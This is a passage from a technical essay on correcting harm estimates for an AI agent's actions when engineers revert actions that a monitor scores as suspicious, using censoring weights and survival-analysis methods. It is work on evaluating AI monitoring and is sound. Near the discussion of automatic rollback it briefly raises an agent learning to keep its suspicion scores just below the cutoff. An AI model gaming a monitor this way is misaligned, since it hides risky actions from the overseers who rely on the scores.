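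Suppose, again with invented numbers, that age and session features make no difference and the fitted log odds of leaving in a given week are −3.46 + 0.52 × score. An action with a score of 1 has log odds of −2.94, which is a 5% chance of leaving. An action with a score of 4 has log odds of −1.38, which is a 20% chance. The weekly chances of staying are 0.95 and 0.80.

The retention probability up to week t is the product of the weekly chances of staying, and the censoring weight is its inverse:

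K(t) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₜ)

W(t) = 1 / K(t)

If an action has a score of 1 for three weeks and 4 for the next two, its retention probability after five weeks is 0.95³ × 0.80² = 0.55, and its weight is 1.8. *Inverse Probability of Censoring Weights*, a guide to software for trials in which patients switch treatments, uses the same product. Statisticians call these weights unstabilised, and they are never less than 1. (Stabilised weights, which add a numerator to reduce the variation, are one response to extreme weights.)

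Small differences in the weekly chance of staying become large differences in weight over a long follow-up. After twelve weeks, an action with a weekly chance of 0.95 has a retention probability of 0.54 and a weight of 1.9. With a weekly chance of 0.80, the retention probability is 0.069 and the weight is 14.6. Estimation errors compound in the same way. If the true weekly chance is 0.80 but the model estimates 0.77, the weight after twelve weeks is 23 instead of 14.6.

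The analyst also needs to decide whether harm or reversion counts first when both could fall in the same interval. If harm counts first, people had five weeks to revert an action that causes harm in week six. Its weight should then have five factors, and its sixth row should stay out of the reversion model. Under the software guide's assumption that patients switch at the start of each treatment cycle, the weight would have six factors. If an action has a 0.80 chance of staying in place each week, the extra factor raises the weight by a quarter, which is another reason to prefer short intervals.

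### Separate models for reversion and abandonment

People revert and abandon actions for different reasons. A high score makes an engineer more likely to revert a change, but it could make a team less likely to stop watching it. One model of leaving for any reason would have to describe both effects with a single coefficient. It is usually better to fit two models and multiply the results:

chance of staying = chance of no reversion × chance of no abandonment, given no reversion

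If engineers revert 10 of 100 similar actions, the chance that an action is not reverted is 0.90. If teams then abandon 18 of the remaining 90, the chance that an unreverted action is not abandoned is 0.80. The product is 0.72, which matches the 72 actions still in place and under observation, and the weight is 1 / 0.72 = 1.39.

Voinot, Simon-Tillaux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* that the chances can be multiplied even if reversion and abandonment are not independent. The second model only has to use actions that nobody has reverted. Dividing the 18 abandoned actions by the original 100 would make the second chance 0.82 and the product 0.74, which is too high.

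Voinot and colleagues studied how long breast cancer patients should take the drug tamoxifen. They censored patients who departed from the treatment schedule under study, and other patients dropped out of follow-up. In simulations with 500 to 8,000 patients, weights that ignored the drop-outs gave biased results, and the bias grew as dropping out became more closely tied to prognosis. Separate, correctly specified models for the two kinds of censoring performed well, although the estimates varied a lot in the hardest scenario because some weights were extreme.

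A single model for both kinds of censoring was biased in some scenarios, but the single logistic model often did reasonably well. Voinot and colleagues note that one model may give less variable estimates, because using two means dividing by the product of two probabilities, which can produce very large weights when both are small. If a company has only a handful of abandoned actions, its data may support only a single model.

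### Straight lines, curves and jumps

The logistic equation above assumes that each extra point of score multiplies the odds of leaving by the same amount, about 1.7 in the example. Alerts make this unlikely. If the system sends an alert at a score of 4 and engineers mostly ignore anything lower, the chance of reversion will be nearly flat up to 3 and then jump. The fitted equation will then predict too many reversions just below the threshold and too few just above it. As a result, surviving actions just above the threshold get too little weight, and because they tend to be riskier, the estimate of harm is too low.

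The analyst can model a jump in the effect with a yes-or-no term for whether somebody saw an alert, since an alert that nobody opened should have no effect. Where the effect changes gradually, the analyst can use a spline, a smooth curve made by joining short polynomial pieces. The software guide uses splines for the effect of time since the start of treatment, and they work equally well for monitor scores from 0 to 100.

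Farahmand and colleagues measured how much the shape can matter in a simulation study of decision curve analysis, a way of judging whether doctors should use a model's risk predictions to choose whom to treat. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above some threshold z. The net benefit is the share of all patients who are treated and would have had the event, minus z / (1 − z) times the share who are treated needlessly. Censoring hides whether some patients would have had the event, so the calculation needs a correction.

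The simulated patients had two risk factors that raised the chance of an event, and 30% of the patients would have an event within five years. In the nonlinear scenario, the rate of censoring rose with the first factor and then levelled off. The rate was lowest at middle values of the second factor and higher at both extremes, a pattern that a straight line cannot represent. The researchers drew 1,000 datasets for each censoring rate, each with about 100 observed events, and compared three estimates. One used Kaplan–Meier. The other two used weights from a Cox model, the standard regression for time-to-event data, with either straight-line effects or splines. When 30% of people were censored, the average errors were as follows.

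| Risk threshold for treatment | Kaplan–Meier | Weights, straight lines | Weights, splines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.8% | −8.0% | +0.1% |
| 10% | −17.7% | −10.9% | −0.1% |
| 25% | −17.9% | −14.1% | +0.5% |
| 75% | −16.0% | −12.1% | +17.7% |

At the three lower thresholds, the straight-line weights removed between a fifth and a half of the error, and the spline weights removed nearly all of it. Coverage of the 90% confidence intervals followed the same pattern. At the 10% threshold, the intervals contained the true value 46% of the time with Kaplan–Meier, 72% with straight-line weights and 90% with spline weights.

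At the 75% threshold, the spline weights overestimated net benefit by about as much as Kaplan–Meier underestimated it. The true net benefit there was only about a third of its value at the 10% threshold, so the same absolute error is larger in relative terms. Only about one person in eight had a predicted risk that high. A company that wants estimates for its few highest-scoring actions would be in a similar position.

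When censoring was unrelated to the risk factors or depended on them linearly, splines were unnecessary but performed about as well as the simpler model, so it seems sensible to use them by default. However, the study's weights used only measurements from the start of follow-up, and suspicion scores that change every week require a more complex model.

### Cox models and machine learning

A Cox model can replace logistic regression for agents' actions too. It models the rate of leaving at each moment, and according to the software guide, the analyst can merge neighbouring rows where nothing has changed. With short intervals the two models should give similar weights, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience.

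Machine-learning methods can find jumps and combinations of features the analyst didn't think of, but they need careful tuning. In *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*, Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025) used censoring weights to measure the accuracy of survival predictions, with records from 121,798 breast cancer patients. They tried modelling censoring with random forests, which average many decision trees. With the software's default settings, the measured accuracy depended on which part of the data they had fitted the forest to, but the results converged after tuning. Farahmand and colleagues add that flexible methods need large samples, and that any error in the estimated probabilities passes directly into the weighted result.

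A flexible method can also memorise its data. It would then predict that the actions that stayed were almost certain to stay and give them weights close to 1, which would remove the correction. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the actions into, say, five groups and predicts the retention probabilities for each group using a model fitted on the other four. All rows for one action must go in the same group. So should all the changes that an engineer rolled back in one commit, because the rollback was a single decision.

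Researchers disagree about how much this separation matters. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) estimates censoring on an independent training sample and treats the weights as fixed. Prince and colleagues found that the choice of data usually made little difference, and that fitting the censoring model to the same data they were evaluating was sometimes slightly better. But their measure of prediction error was fairly resistant to overfitting, and a harm rate that depends on a dozen observed harms may be less resistant. Fitting on all the data is reasonable for a logistic regression with a few features and hundreds of reversions, but cross-fitting is worth the extra work for a random forest.

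### Which features to include

The model should start with the variables that influence both harm and whether an action is reverted or abandoned. For an agent's actions, these will usually include the suspicion score, the type of task, the permissions the agent had and the size of the change. In the simulations by Farahmand and colleagues, leaving out one of two shared causes produced errors of up to 23%, although that was still better than using no weights. They recommend choosing the variables before looking at the data, by drawing a diagram of causes with people who know why patients leave, which for agents means the engineers who revert the changes.

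Features that predict harm but have no effect on who leaves can be included in the weighting model without doing damage. According to *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting*, including such variables typically makes an estimate more precise. In simulations reported in *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (2024), adding one made no difference to bias or overall error.

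Features that predict leaving but not harm are more troublesome. Suppose 50 actions happen in office hours, when engineers revert half of them, and 50 happen at night, when they revert a tenth. The risk of harm is the same at both times. If the model ignores the time of day, all 70 survivors get a weight of 1.43. If it includes the time, the 25 daytime survivors get a weight of 2 and the 45 night-time survivors get a weight of 1.11. Both estimates are right on average, but when harms are rare the second has about 9% more variance, because it depends more heavily on fewer actions. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* recommends omitting such variables for this reason, and warns that the model that best predicts who gets a treatment is not the best one for weighting.

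Analysts can't easily be sure that a feature is unrelated to harm. For example, agents may do riskier maintenance work at night, and then leaving out the time of day would bias the estimate, which is usually worse than a 9% increase in variance. When in doubt, the analyst should include the feature unless it produces very large weights. The alert threshold should normally be included too. Among actions with the same score, a lower threshold causes more reversions without making the actions more dangerous, but the company may have changed the threshold at the same time as the agent, and the model needs the threshold to locate the jump in reversions.

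### Which probabilities have to be right

A model is calibrated if the events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The censoring model must be calibrated because its probabilities go directly into the weights. The monitor doesn't have to be, because the censoring model uses the monitor's scores only to compare similar actions and estimate how often they leave observation. It wouldn't matter, for example, if a score of 4 was meant to indicate an 80% chance of harm and only 20% of such actions caused any. If the monitor doubled all its scores, the coefficient b would halve and every weight would stay the same. The scores still have to carry information about risk.

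To check the censoring model, the analyst can group the rows into bands by predicted chance of leaving and compare the average prediction in each band with the share that left. If actions with a predicted 20% chance of leaving each week actually left 17% of the time, their weights will be far too large by week twelve. The comparison is worth repeating within each monitor version and task type, because errors in different groups can cancel out.

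A quicker check is to add up the weights over all the actions with known outcomes. The total should be close to the number of actions at the start. *Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) for linear regression* (Ozenne, 2023) illustrates this with 2,000 simulated patients with depression, whose scores fell by 37.5 points on average under treatment. Severely depressed patients improved more but also dropped out more often, so the average fall among the patients who remained was only 31.5 points. Weights based on severity added up to 2,000 and gave an estimate of 37.4.

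Ozenne then pretended not to know who was severely depressed and based the weights on each patient's first depression score, which is only a rough guide to severity. The sum of these weights, 2,039, looked fine, but the estimate was 36.1, so about a quarter of the original error remained.

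## Turning the weights into a corrected harm estimate

In the invented example where the risk without reversion is 6.0%, the retention probability is 720/800, or 0.90, for low-scoring actions and 50/200, or 0.25, for high-scoring ones. The censoring weights are the inverses of these probabilities, 1.11 and 4.

| Suspicion score (all numbers invented) | Left in place | Weight | Weighted actions | Harms seen | Weighted harms |
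|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 720 | 1.11 | 800 | 18 | 20 |
| High | 50 | 4 | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| All | 770 | | 1,000 | 28 | 60 |

Dividing the 60 weighted harms by 1,000 gives 6.0%, whereas the unweighted estimate was 28 out of 770, or 3.6%.

The correction costs some precision, because the estimate now leans on fewer actions. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

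1,000² / (720 × 1.11² + 50 × 4²) = 592

By this measure, the 770 retained actions hold as much information as 592 equally weighted ones. The 50 high-scoring actions account for almost half the denominator.

### Why weighting recovers the risk

Suppose for now that all reversions happen on day one. Let L be an action's logged history, and let D be 1 if the action stayed in place and under observation. As before, Y is 1 if harm appeared by day 60, and Y(r=0) is its value if nobody could revert the action. The retention probability K is Pr(D = 1 | L). The weighted estimate is the average of D × Y / K over all actions, and its expected value is:

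E[D × Y / K]

= E[D × Y(r=0) / K] (consistency)

= E[Pr(D = 1 | L) × Pr(Y(r=0) = 1 | L) / K] (censoring at random)

= E[Pr(Y(r=0) = 1 | L)] (positivity, and a correct K)

= Pr[Y(r=0) = 1]

The last line is the risk without reversion. Consistency means that an action that stayed in place has the same outcome it would have had if nobody could revert it. This can fail when engineers keep a suspicious change but add a safeguard around it, because the log then records the outcome with the safeguard.

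Censoring at random means that, among actions with the same logged history, the ones that stayed have the same risk of harm as the ones that people removed. Given that history, the probability that an action both stays and would cause harm is then the product of the two separate probabilities. If the assumption fails, the product is wrong, and no later step in the derivation corrects it.

Pr(D = 1 | L) and K cancel only if positivity holds. If engineers revert every action with a certain history, K is zero for that history and we can't divide by it. K must also be the true retention probability.

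When people revert actions over many weeks, the same argument applies to each interval in turn. Among actions with the same history so far, those reverted in week three would have had the same future risk as those left in place, so the weights of the remaining actions increase to account for the reverted ones.

### Same weights, different estimates

When reversions are spread over time, unlike in the day-one example, an action's weight depends on how long it had to stay in place for its outcome to be known. An action that is still in place and harmless on day 60 had to stay for 60 days, so its weight is 1/K(60), where K(60) is the retention probability up to day 60. An action whose harm appeared on day 10 had to stay only until day 10, so its weight is 1/K(10). *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that both weightings are right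 on average. But there are several ways to build a survival curve from them, and the curves can differ widely on the same data.

| Construction | Estimated share of actions still harmless at time t |
|---|---|
| Weighted product-limit | The Kaplan–Meier formula with weighted counts: ∏ (1 − weighted harms at s / weighted actions at risk at s), over harm times s up to t |
| Weighted average at each time | The total weight at t of the actions in place and harmless at t, divided by n |
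| Fixed weights, earlier harms | 1 minus the total weight of the harms seen before t, divided by n |
| Fixed weights, later harms | The total weight of the harms seen at t or later, divided by n |

Here n is the number of actions at the start. In the weighted product-limit estimator, each action's weight changes during follow-up, and an action that somebody reverts on day 40 counts in the denominator on day 30. In the fixed-weight forms, each observed harm keeps the weight it had on the day it appeared, and the harmless actions affect the estimate only through n.

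The calculation that gave 6.0% used fixed weights on earlier harms. The weighted product-limit and the weighted average also give 6.0%, because the weights in that example match the shares that engineers kept. In practice, the weights rarely match those shares exactly. Suppose the retention model is fitted to a longer record and gives high-scoring actions a 25% retention probability, but engineers happen to keep 40 or 60 of the 200 instead of 50. A fifth of the kept actions cause harm, as before, and the low-scoring actions behave as expected.

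| High-scoring actions kept (all numbers invented) | Weighted product-limit | Weighted average at each time | Fixed weights, earlier harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, with 8 harms | 5.4% | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| 50, with 10 harms | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 60, with 12 harms | 6.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

The weighted average does badly because it estimates the harm rate by subtracting the weighted harmless share from 100%. When engineers keep 60 high-scoring actions, the weights add up to 1,040 instead of 1,000, and the 40 surplus actions cancel out most of the harm in the estimate. A slightly larger surplus would make the estimated harm rate negative. The weighted product-limit avoids this problem by dividing by the actual total of the weights at each step. The difference matters particularly for delayed harm, because a 4% error in the total weight is small relative to the harmless share but large relative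 to a 6% harm rate.

Chen and colleagues tested the constructions on simulated subjects whose two measured characteristics influenced both the event and the censoring. They varied the censoring so that they observed the event in 27%, 45% or 60% of subjects, and drew 1,000 datasets at each of three sample sizes (100, 500 and 5,000). All the weights used the true censoring probabilities, so any differences came from the construction alone. The table gives the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, for 100 subjects under the heaviest censoring.

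| Estimator | Time 1, when 6.5% have had the event | Time 5, when 68% have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted Kaplan–Meier | 0.028 | 0.163 |
| Weighted product-limit | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| Weighted average at each time | 0.094 | 0.237 |
| Fixed weights, earlier harms | 0.034 | 0.386 |
| Fixed weights, later harms | 0.570 | 0.414 |

At the latest time, the weighted product-limit estimate had the lowest error, at 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the unweighted Kaplan–Meier estimate and 0.39 for fixed weights on earlier harms. The fixed-weight estimate did worse than using no weights even though its weights were correct and it had almost no bias. Its error came from adding up a few very large weights with nothing in the denominator to offset them.

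Time 1 is closer to a study of delayed harm, because few subjects had had the event by then. The weighted average had an error of 0.094, larger than the true value of 0.065, and over a fifth of its estimates fell outside the possible range of 0 to 1. The unweighted estimate was slightly better than the weighted product-limit, because its bias of about 0.01 was too small to matter with only 100 subjects. With 5,000 subjects, the error was 0.011 without weighting and 0.005 with it, because there was enough data for the bias that weighting removes to exceed the noise it adds.

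The constructions also gave different results on real data. Chen and colleagues used records of 1,164 women with HIV and treated the start of effective antiretroviral therapy as censoring, because they wanted the risk of AIDS or death without it. This is similar to treating a reversion as censoring. They observed 359 women develop AIDS or die, yet the weighted average estimated that 97.5% were free of both after 7.9 years. That estimate had risen from lower values earlier, which the weighted product-limit estimate cannot do. Chen and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a medical finding, because their weights used only measurements from the start of the study, while doctors probably also responded to later ones.

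The weighted product-limit estimator is the sensible default for delayed harm. Using fixed weights on earlier harms gives nearly the same estimate when harms are rare and the weights are moderate, and it is easier to check by hand.

### Why some forms fail when follow-up ends on a fixed date

Fixed weights on later harms can estimate the wrong quantity, because the method assumes that every subject who hasn't yet had the event will eventually have it. If researchers can follow people until all of them have died, the weighted later deaths will account for everyone now alive. But most of an agent's actions never cause harm, and follow-up stops after a fixed period, so the weighted later harms don't account for every action that has been harmless so far.

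Suppose that in the invented example, half of the harms in each score group appear by day 30 and the other half appear between then and day 60, when the study ends. The later harms have a total weight of 30. This method divides that weight by 1,000 and estimates that 3% of the actions were still harmless on day 30, when the true share is 97%. A variant divides by 60, the total weight of all observed harms, and gives 50%.

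More data does not remove the error. When Chen and colleagues ended everyone's follow-up at time 6, the estimated share without the event at time 5 settled at 0.092 for fixed weights on later harms and 0.119 for the variant, even with 5,000 subjects and perfectly known weights. The true share was 0.317. The variant's curve always falls smoothly and stays between 0 and 1, so an analyst could not spot the error from its shape. The other three constructions need positivity only up to the time in question, so a study that closes after day 60 can still estimate the risk by day 60.

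### How uncertain the estimate is

Software usually prints a standard error beside a weighted survival curve, but it can be the wrong one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Re-examining and calibrating weighted survival analysis for causal inference*, examined the survival package for the programming language R, which offers two standard errors. The model-based one is appropriate only if a weight of 4 means that the analyst saw four identical subjects. In the running example, it treats all 1,000 actions as if they had been watched and comes to 0.75 percentage points. The robust standard error accounts for one action standing in for four and comes to 1.29 points.

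The robust version treats the weights as known, although the analyst estimated them from the same data. In large samples, this usually makes the standard error too large. If engineers happen to keep only 40 of the 200 high-scoring actions instead of the expected 50, a retention model fitted to those actions raises the weight from 4 to 5, which offsets the shortfall. *Variance Estimation for the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Kaplan–Meier Estimator* (Zhang, Shao and Ye, 2025) proves a version of this for weights that adjust for who received a treatment. In its simulations with 1,000 subjects, the usual formula overstated the variation. *A comparison of Kaplan–Meier-based inverse probability of censoring weighted regression methods* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for censoring weights in regression.

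Allowing for the estimated weights brings the standard error in the example down to about 1.24 points, for a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6% to 8.4%. The interval is wide, but the correction is still worthwhile because the uncorrected figure is 2.4 points too low. The effective sample size of 592 overstates the precision. An unweighted sample of that size would have a standard error of 0.98 points, and the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 365 fully followed actions. The formula for effective sample size depends only on how uneven the weights are, so it doesn't account for the largest weights here falling on the riskiest actions.

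These formulas are less trustworthy in small samples. *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses* (2025) finds that robust standard errors then tend to be too small, and recommends the bootstrap. *Inverse Probability Weighting for Recurrent Event Models* (2025) sets out the procedure, which for agents' actions would be:

1. Draw subjects at random from the original data, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. If a subject comes up twice, treat the copies as two separate subjects.
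2. Fit the retention models again on the new dataset and compute new weights.
3. Compute the harm estimate.
4. Repeat several hundred times. The middle 95% of the estimates form the confidence interval.

The second step is slow because it requires fitting the models, but skipping it leaves chance imbalances in a new dataset uncorrected when the real analysis would have corrected them. In simulations reported in *Improving Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Target Trial Emulation* (2026), intervals computed with fixed weights contained the true value somewhat less often than they should have, particularly with 300 or 500 subjects. *Inference with weights* (2025) finds that repeating the whole procedure, including the weights, gives intervals that contain the true value about as often as intended.

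The analyst also has to decide what counts as a subject, because actions that share a user, a session or a code repository are not independent evidence. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) advises drawing whole groups when observations depend on one another. If all ten high-scoring harms in the example came from one small repository, drawing individual actions would produce about ten such harms every time, and the interval would look reasonable. Drawing whole repositories would leave that repository out of about 37% of the new datasets, and the estimate in those would fall to around 2%. The interval from drawing whole repositories better reflects the uncertainty, because most of the evidence for high risk comes from a single project. If groups overlap, as when one user works in many repositories, drawing the larger unit is safest.

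Every method is less reliable when very few harms are observed. In the example, 10 of the 50 retained high-scoring actions caused harm. An exact calculation puts the underlying rate between 10% and 34%, so these 10 harms could represent between 20 and 67 harms among the original 200 actions.

The bootstrap fails when a heavily weighted group has no observed harms. Suppose engineers had kept only 10 of the 200 high-scoring actions, each with a weight of 20, and none had caused harm. If the true risk were 20%, all ten would be harmless about one time in nine. The estimate would be 2.0%, all of it from low-scoring actions. No resampled dataset could contain a high-scoring harm, so the bootstrap interval would be calculated as if high-scoring actions carried no risk. Yet ten harmless actions are compatible with a risk of up to 26%, which would add 5.2 points to the estimate. The analyst should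 therefore report the number of observed harms in each score band, and calculate an exact upper limit on the risk in any band that has none.

None of these intervals allows for a wrong retention model. In simulations by Farahmand and colleagues, leaving out one of the two shared causes of censoring and harm reduced the coverage of nominal 90% intervals to as low as 42%, even with the censoring model refitted in each of 500 bootstrap samples.

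### Grading earlier risk forecasts

A company may have forecast the risk of each action before the outcomes came in, for example by converting suspicion scores into probabilities of harm. It can use the same weights to evaluate those forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm), so a lower score is better.

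Reversions hide many of the outcomes, so the analyst weights the ones that remain. If q is the forecast probability that an action causes harm by day 60, the weighted Brier score is:

(1/n) × [Σ W(T) × (1 − q)² + Σ W(60) × q²]

The first sum covers the harms observed by day 60, where T is the day each harm appeared. The second covers the actions still in place and harmless on day 60. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows that, with correct weights, this score has the same expected value as the score without censoring.

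Two invented forecasts for the running example show what the weights change. An optimistic forecast correctly gives low-scoring actions a 2.5% risk but gives high-scoring actions 5%, when their true risk is 20%. A pessimistic forecast is right about the high-scoring actions but gives the low-scoring ones a 7% risk.

| Forecast (all numbers invented) | Unweighted Brier score | Weighted Brier score | Average forecast | Weighted harm rate |
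|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.0346 | 0.0560 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0.0351 | 0.0531 | 9.6% | 6.0% |

Without weights, the optimistic forecast looks better than the pessimistic one because engineers removed most of the actions it was wrong about. Weighting reverses their ranking. The last two columns show that neither forecast is well calibrated. Compared with the harm that would have occurred, the optimistic forecast predicts half as much and the pessimistic one predicts 1.6 times as much.

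Brier scores are hard to interpret on their own when harms are rare. Giving every action the same 6% risk would score 0.0564. Giving each action its group's exact risk, which is the best possible forecast from these two groups, would score 0.0515, only 9% better.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, used this approach to grade forecasts of how patients waiting for a liver would fare over three years without a transplant. They fitted the forecasts on 70% of 43,190 patient records and graded them on the rest. They censored patients at transplantation and weighted those still waiting, much as one would censor an action at reversion. The forecasts put the average risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list at 54.1%, and the weighted outcomes were close to this. In their simulations, checking forecasts only against patients who had never received treatment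 made a good model look no better than giving everyone the average risk. When they deliberately broke the assumptions behind the weights, the weighted measures were still less biased than that check in about 90% of comparisons.

A forecast has to be graded against the quantity it predicts. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) distinguishes the risk of cardiovascular disease under the statin prescribing of the time from the risk if nobody started statins. A team that correctly forecast a 2.8% risk under oversight would score badly if graded against a weighted harm rate of 6.0%.

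Default software settings can undo the correction. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) points out that standard implementations of the weighted Brier score take their weights from a plain Kaplan–Meier curve for censoring. In the example, this would give all 770 retained actions the same weight of 1.30, and the optimistic forecast would again have the best score.

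A retention model can also use too much information. Kvamme and Borgan studied customers of a music streaming service, whose follow-up all ended on the same date, whenever they had joined. One forecasting method dropped censored customers, which makes people seem more likely to cancel than they are, yet it got better weighted scores at long durations than a method that handled censoring properly. If the features reveal when a customer joined, they also reveal when follow-up must end, so the estimated retention probability approaches either one or zero. The remaining customers then get weights close to one, and the correction disappears. For agents, including an action's start date and the study's closing date would cause the same problem. The remedy is again to include only actions that are at least sixty days old at closing, and to use the weights only for reversion and abandonment.

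Small samples are a problem here too. Prince and colleagues found that with few subjects or few events, the weighted Brier score was often off by 0.2 to 0.3, while the true score of any useful forecast lies between 0 and 0.25. They capped the weights at 5, so a few very large weights did not cause these errors.

No weighting can grade forecasts for actions that engineers always revert. If they had reverted all 200 high-scoring actions in the example, the remaining weights would add up to 800, leaving those 200 unrepresented. Forecasts of 5% and 90% for them would get the same grade. The overall risk without reversion could be anything from 2%, if all 200 were harmless, to 22%, if all of them would have caused harm. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives such ranges for the average loss in the worst cases and treats the range as the result.

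Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption in such data, since outcomes are never observed for the cases people find easiest to reject. Nobody can assess the people or the model on those cases. A good monitor makes positivity more likely to fail, because engineers who trust its highest scores will revert everything that receives one.

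*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses the same gap for neurological patients, where treatment decisions hid whether the patients would have recovered. It uses medical experts' guesses about those outcomes. A company could similarly ask engineers what each reverted change would have done, but it would then grade its forecasts by their agreement with engineers who may already have judged those changes too dangerous to keep.

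## When suspicion scores make censoring at random credible

Every corrected estimate above depends on censoring at random: given the logged history, the actions that people reverted or abandoned were as risky as the ones that stayed. If all reversions happen on day one, the assumption is:

Y(r=0) ⊥ R | L

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among actions with the same". As before, R is the reversion, L is the logged history and Y(r=0) is the outcome without reversion, but L now stops at the decision and Y(r=0) also assumes that nobody stops watching. *A Targeted Learning Framework for Estimating Restricted Mean Survival Time Difference* (Jin and Fang, 2026) uses the name "censoring at random" for a version like this, which relies only on information from the start of follow-up.

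When people revert or abandon actions over many weeks, the assumption has to hold again each week:

Y(r=0) ⊥ C(k) | L(k), among actions still in place, observed and harmless at the start of week k

Here C(k) is 1 if the action leaves observation during week k, and L(k) is everything logged before that week, including the latest suspicion score. *Constructing optimal treatment length strategies to maximize quality-adjusted lifetimes* (2024) states the same condition for patients still under observation: given a patient's history, whether the patient is censored next does not depend on prognosis.

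Such conditions are easier to judge using a comparison Robins made. As Richardson and Rotnitzky describe, he likened observational studies to a trial that randomises patients repeatedly, with odds that depend on each patient's treatments and test results so far. An observational study can imitate such a trial if its researchers have recorded enough. For an agent's actions, the question is whether a lottery whose odds depended only on the log could have produced the company's reversions. Answering it requires finding out who reverted which actions, what they knew and why they acted.

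### Two ways the assumption can hold

Let V stand for everything that influenced a reversion but isn't in the log. Censoring at random holds if V doesn't help predict future harm once we know L. This can happen in two ways.

People may act only on the log, apart from chance influences such as who was on call or how busy they were. V then contains nothing about the action itself. Or people may learn a lot by examining the action, but everything they learn that predicts harm is already in the log. For example, a reviewer might notice that a change affects payments when the log already lists the task type as billing.

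If engineers act only on the log, the score doesn't have to be accurate for censoring at random to hold. Suppose a poor monitor gives 800 actions a low score and 200 a high one, and the high-scoring actions are only twice as risky. Engineers see only the score, and they revert 10% of the low-scoring actions and 75% of the high-scoring ones.

| Suspicion score (all numbers invented) | Actions | Harms if all had stayed | Left in place | Harms seen | Weight | Weighted harms |
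|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 40 | 720 | 36 | 1.11 | 40 |
| High | 200 | 20 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 770 | 41 | | 60 |

The weighted estimate of 6.0% is correct even though the monitor is bad at finding harmful actions, because the score only has to account for which actions people reverted. Each group mixes dangerous and safe actions, but the engineers could not tell which were which either, so the actions they kept in each group have the same mix as the whole group.

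If engineers also read the code, censoring at random requires the score and the session features together to capture everything the engineers saw that predicts harm. With this monitor, they would miss some of it. Running a better monitor over old sessions could then help, because its scores may capture some of what the engineers noticed.

### Automatic rollback above a threshold

Suppose software rolls back every action with a score of 80 or more out of 100, and no human is involved. Only the score influences the decision, and the log records it, so censoring at random holds by construction. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) points out that researchers know such a rule and can check it against the data. The share of actions rolled back should jump from zero at 79 to one at 80. If a few actions with a score of 85 stayed in place, somebody overrode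 the rule, and the analyst needs to know why.

No action with a score of 85 is left to represent the others. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) calls a strict cutoff an extreme case of lack of common support, because units on opposite sides of it can never have the same score. The log still gives some information about risk near the cutoff. If 6% of actions scoring around 72.5 cause harm and 8% of those scoring around 77.5 do, a straight line gives 9% at 80. This assumes that risk doesn't jump at 80. The estimate can also depend on the range of scores used, so *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recommends trying several ranges around the cutoff. Extending the line to a score of 95 gives 15%, but the log would look the same if the true figure were 60%.

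A threshold that changed over time can help. Suppose 100 actions scored 85, and the company rolled back the 40 that the agent took when the threshold was 80 but kept the 60 it took when the threshold was 90. Given both the score and the threshold, the retention probability is always 0 or 1. Given only the score, it is 0.6, so each kept action counts as 1.67 actions. A theorem in *A First Course in Causal Inference* justifies leaving the threshold out here, as long as the threshold is unrelated to harm among actions with the same score. That condition would fail if the company had lowered the threshold because the agent had become more dangerous.

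An analyst should also check how many actions score just above and just below the cutoff. In other fields, a cluster of scores on one side suggests that people have manipulated them. If many agent actions score 78 or 79 and few score 80, users or the agent itself might have learned to stay just below the cutoff. Two actions with a score of 79 could then carry quite different risks.

### A reviewer who sees only the score

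A reviewer who decides from a list of scores alone comes closest to the engineers in the table. Anything unlogged that affects the decision, such as tiredness or a long queue, concerns the reviewer and not the action. Reviewers are also less consistent than software, so some high-scoring actions stay in place and can represent those that don't.

Reviewers who see so little are hard to find. Wikipedia, for example, has long combined machine scores with human reversion, and its reviewers usually see much more than the score. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) examines 23 language editions where a model scored each edit for the probability that it was damaging, and the interface put a coloured flag on edits above certain thresholds. Near the thresholds for "maybe", "likely" and "very likely" damaging, other users reverted about 13%, 45% and 85%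 of edits within 48 hours. Even near the highest threshold, about 15% of edits stayed, although in some editions moderators reverted virtually everything above it.

The same list of edits showed whether the editor had an account and a profile page. Moderators use these as signs of good or bad faith, so an analyst who weighted Wikipedia edits by score alone would leave out part of what moderators acted on. Adding account status to the model would be easy, since it is public. The flag belongs in the model too, because edits just above a threshold were reverted more often than nearly identical edits just below it. (TeBlunthuis and colleagues took their scores from a log made at the time of each edit, since the scoring model kept changing.)

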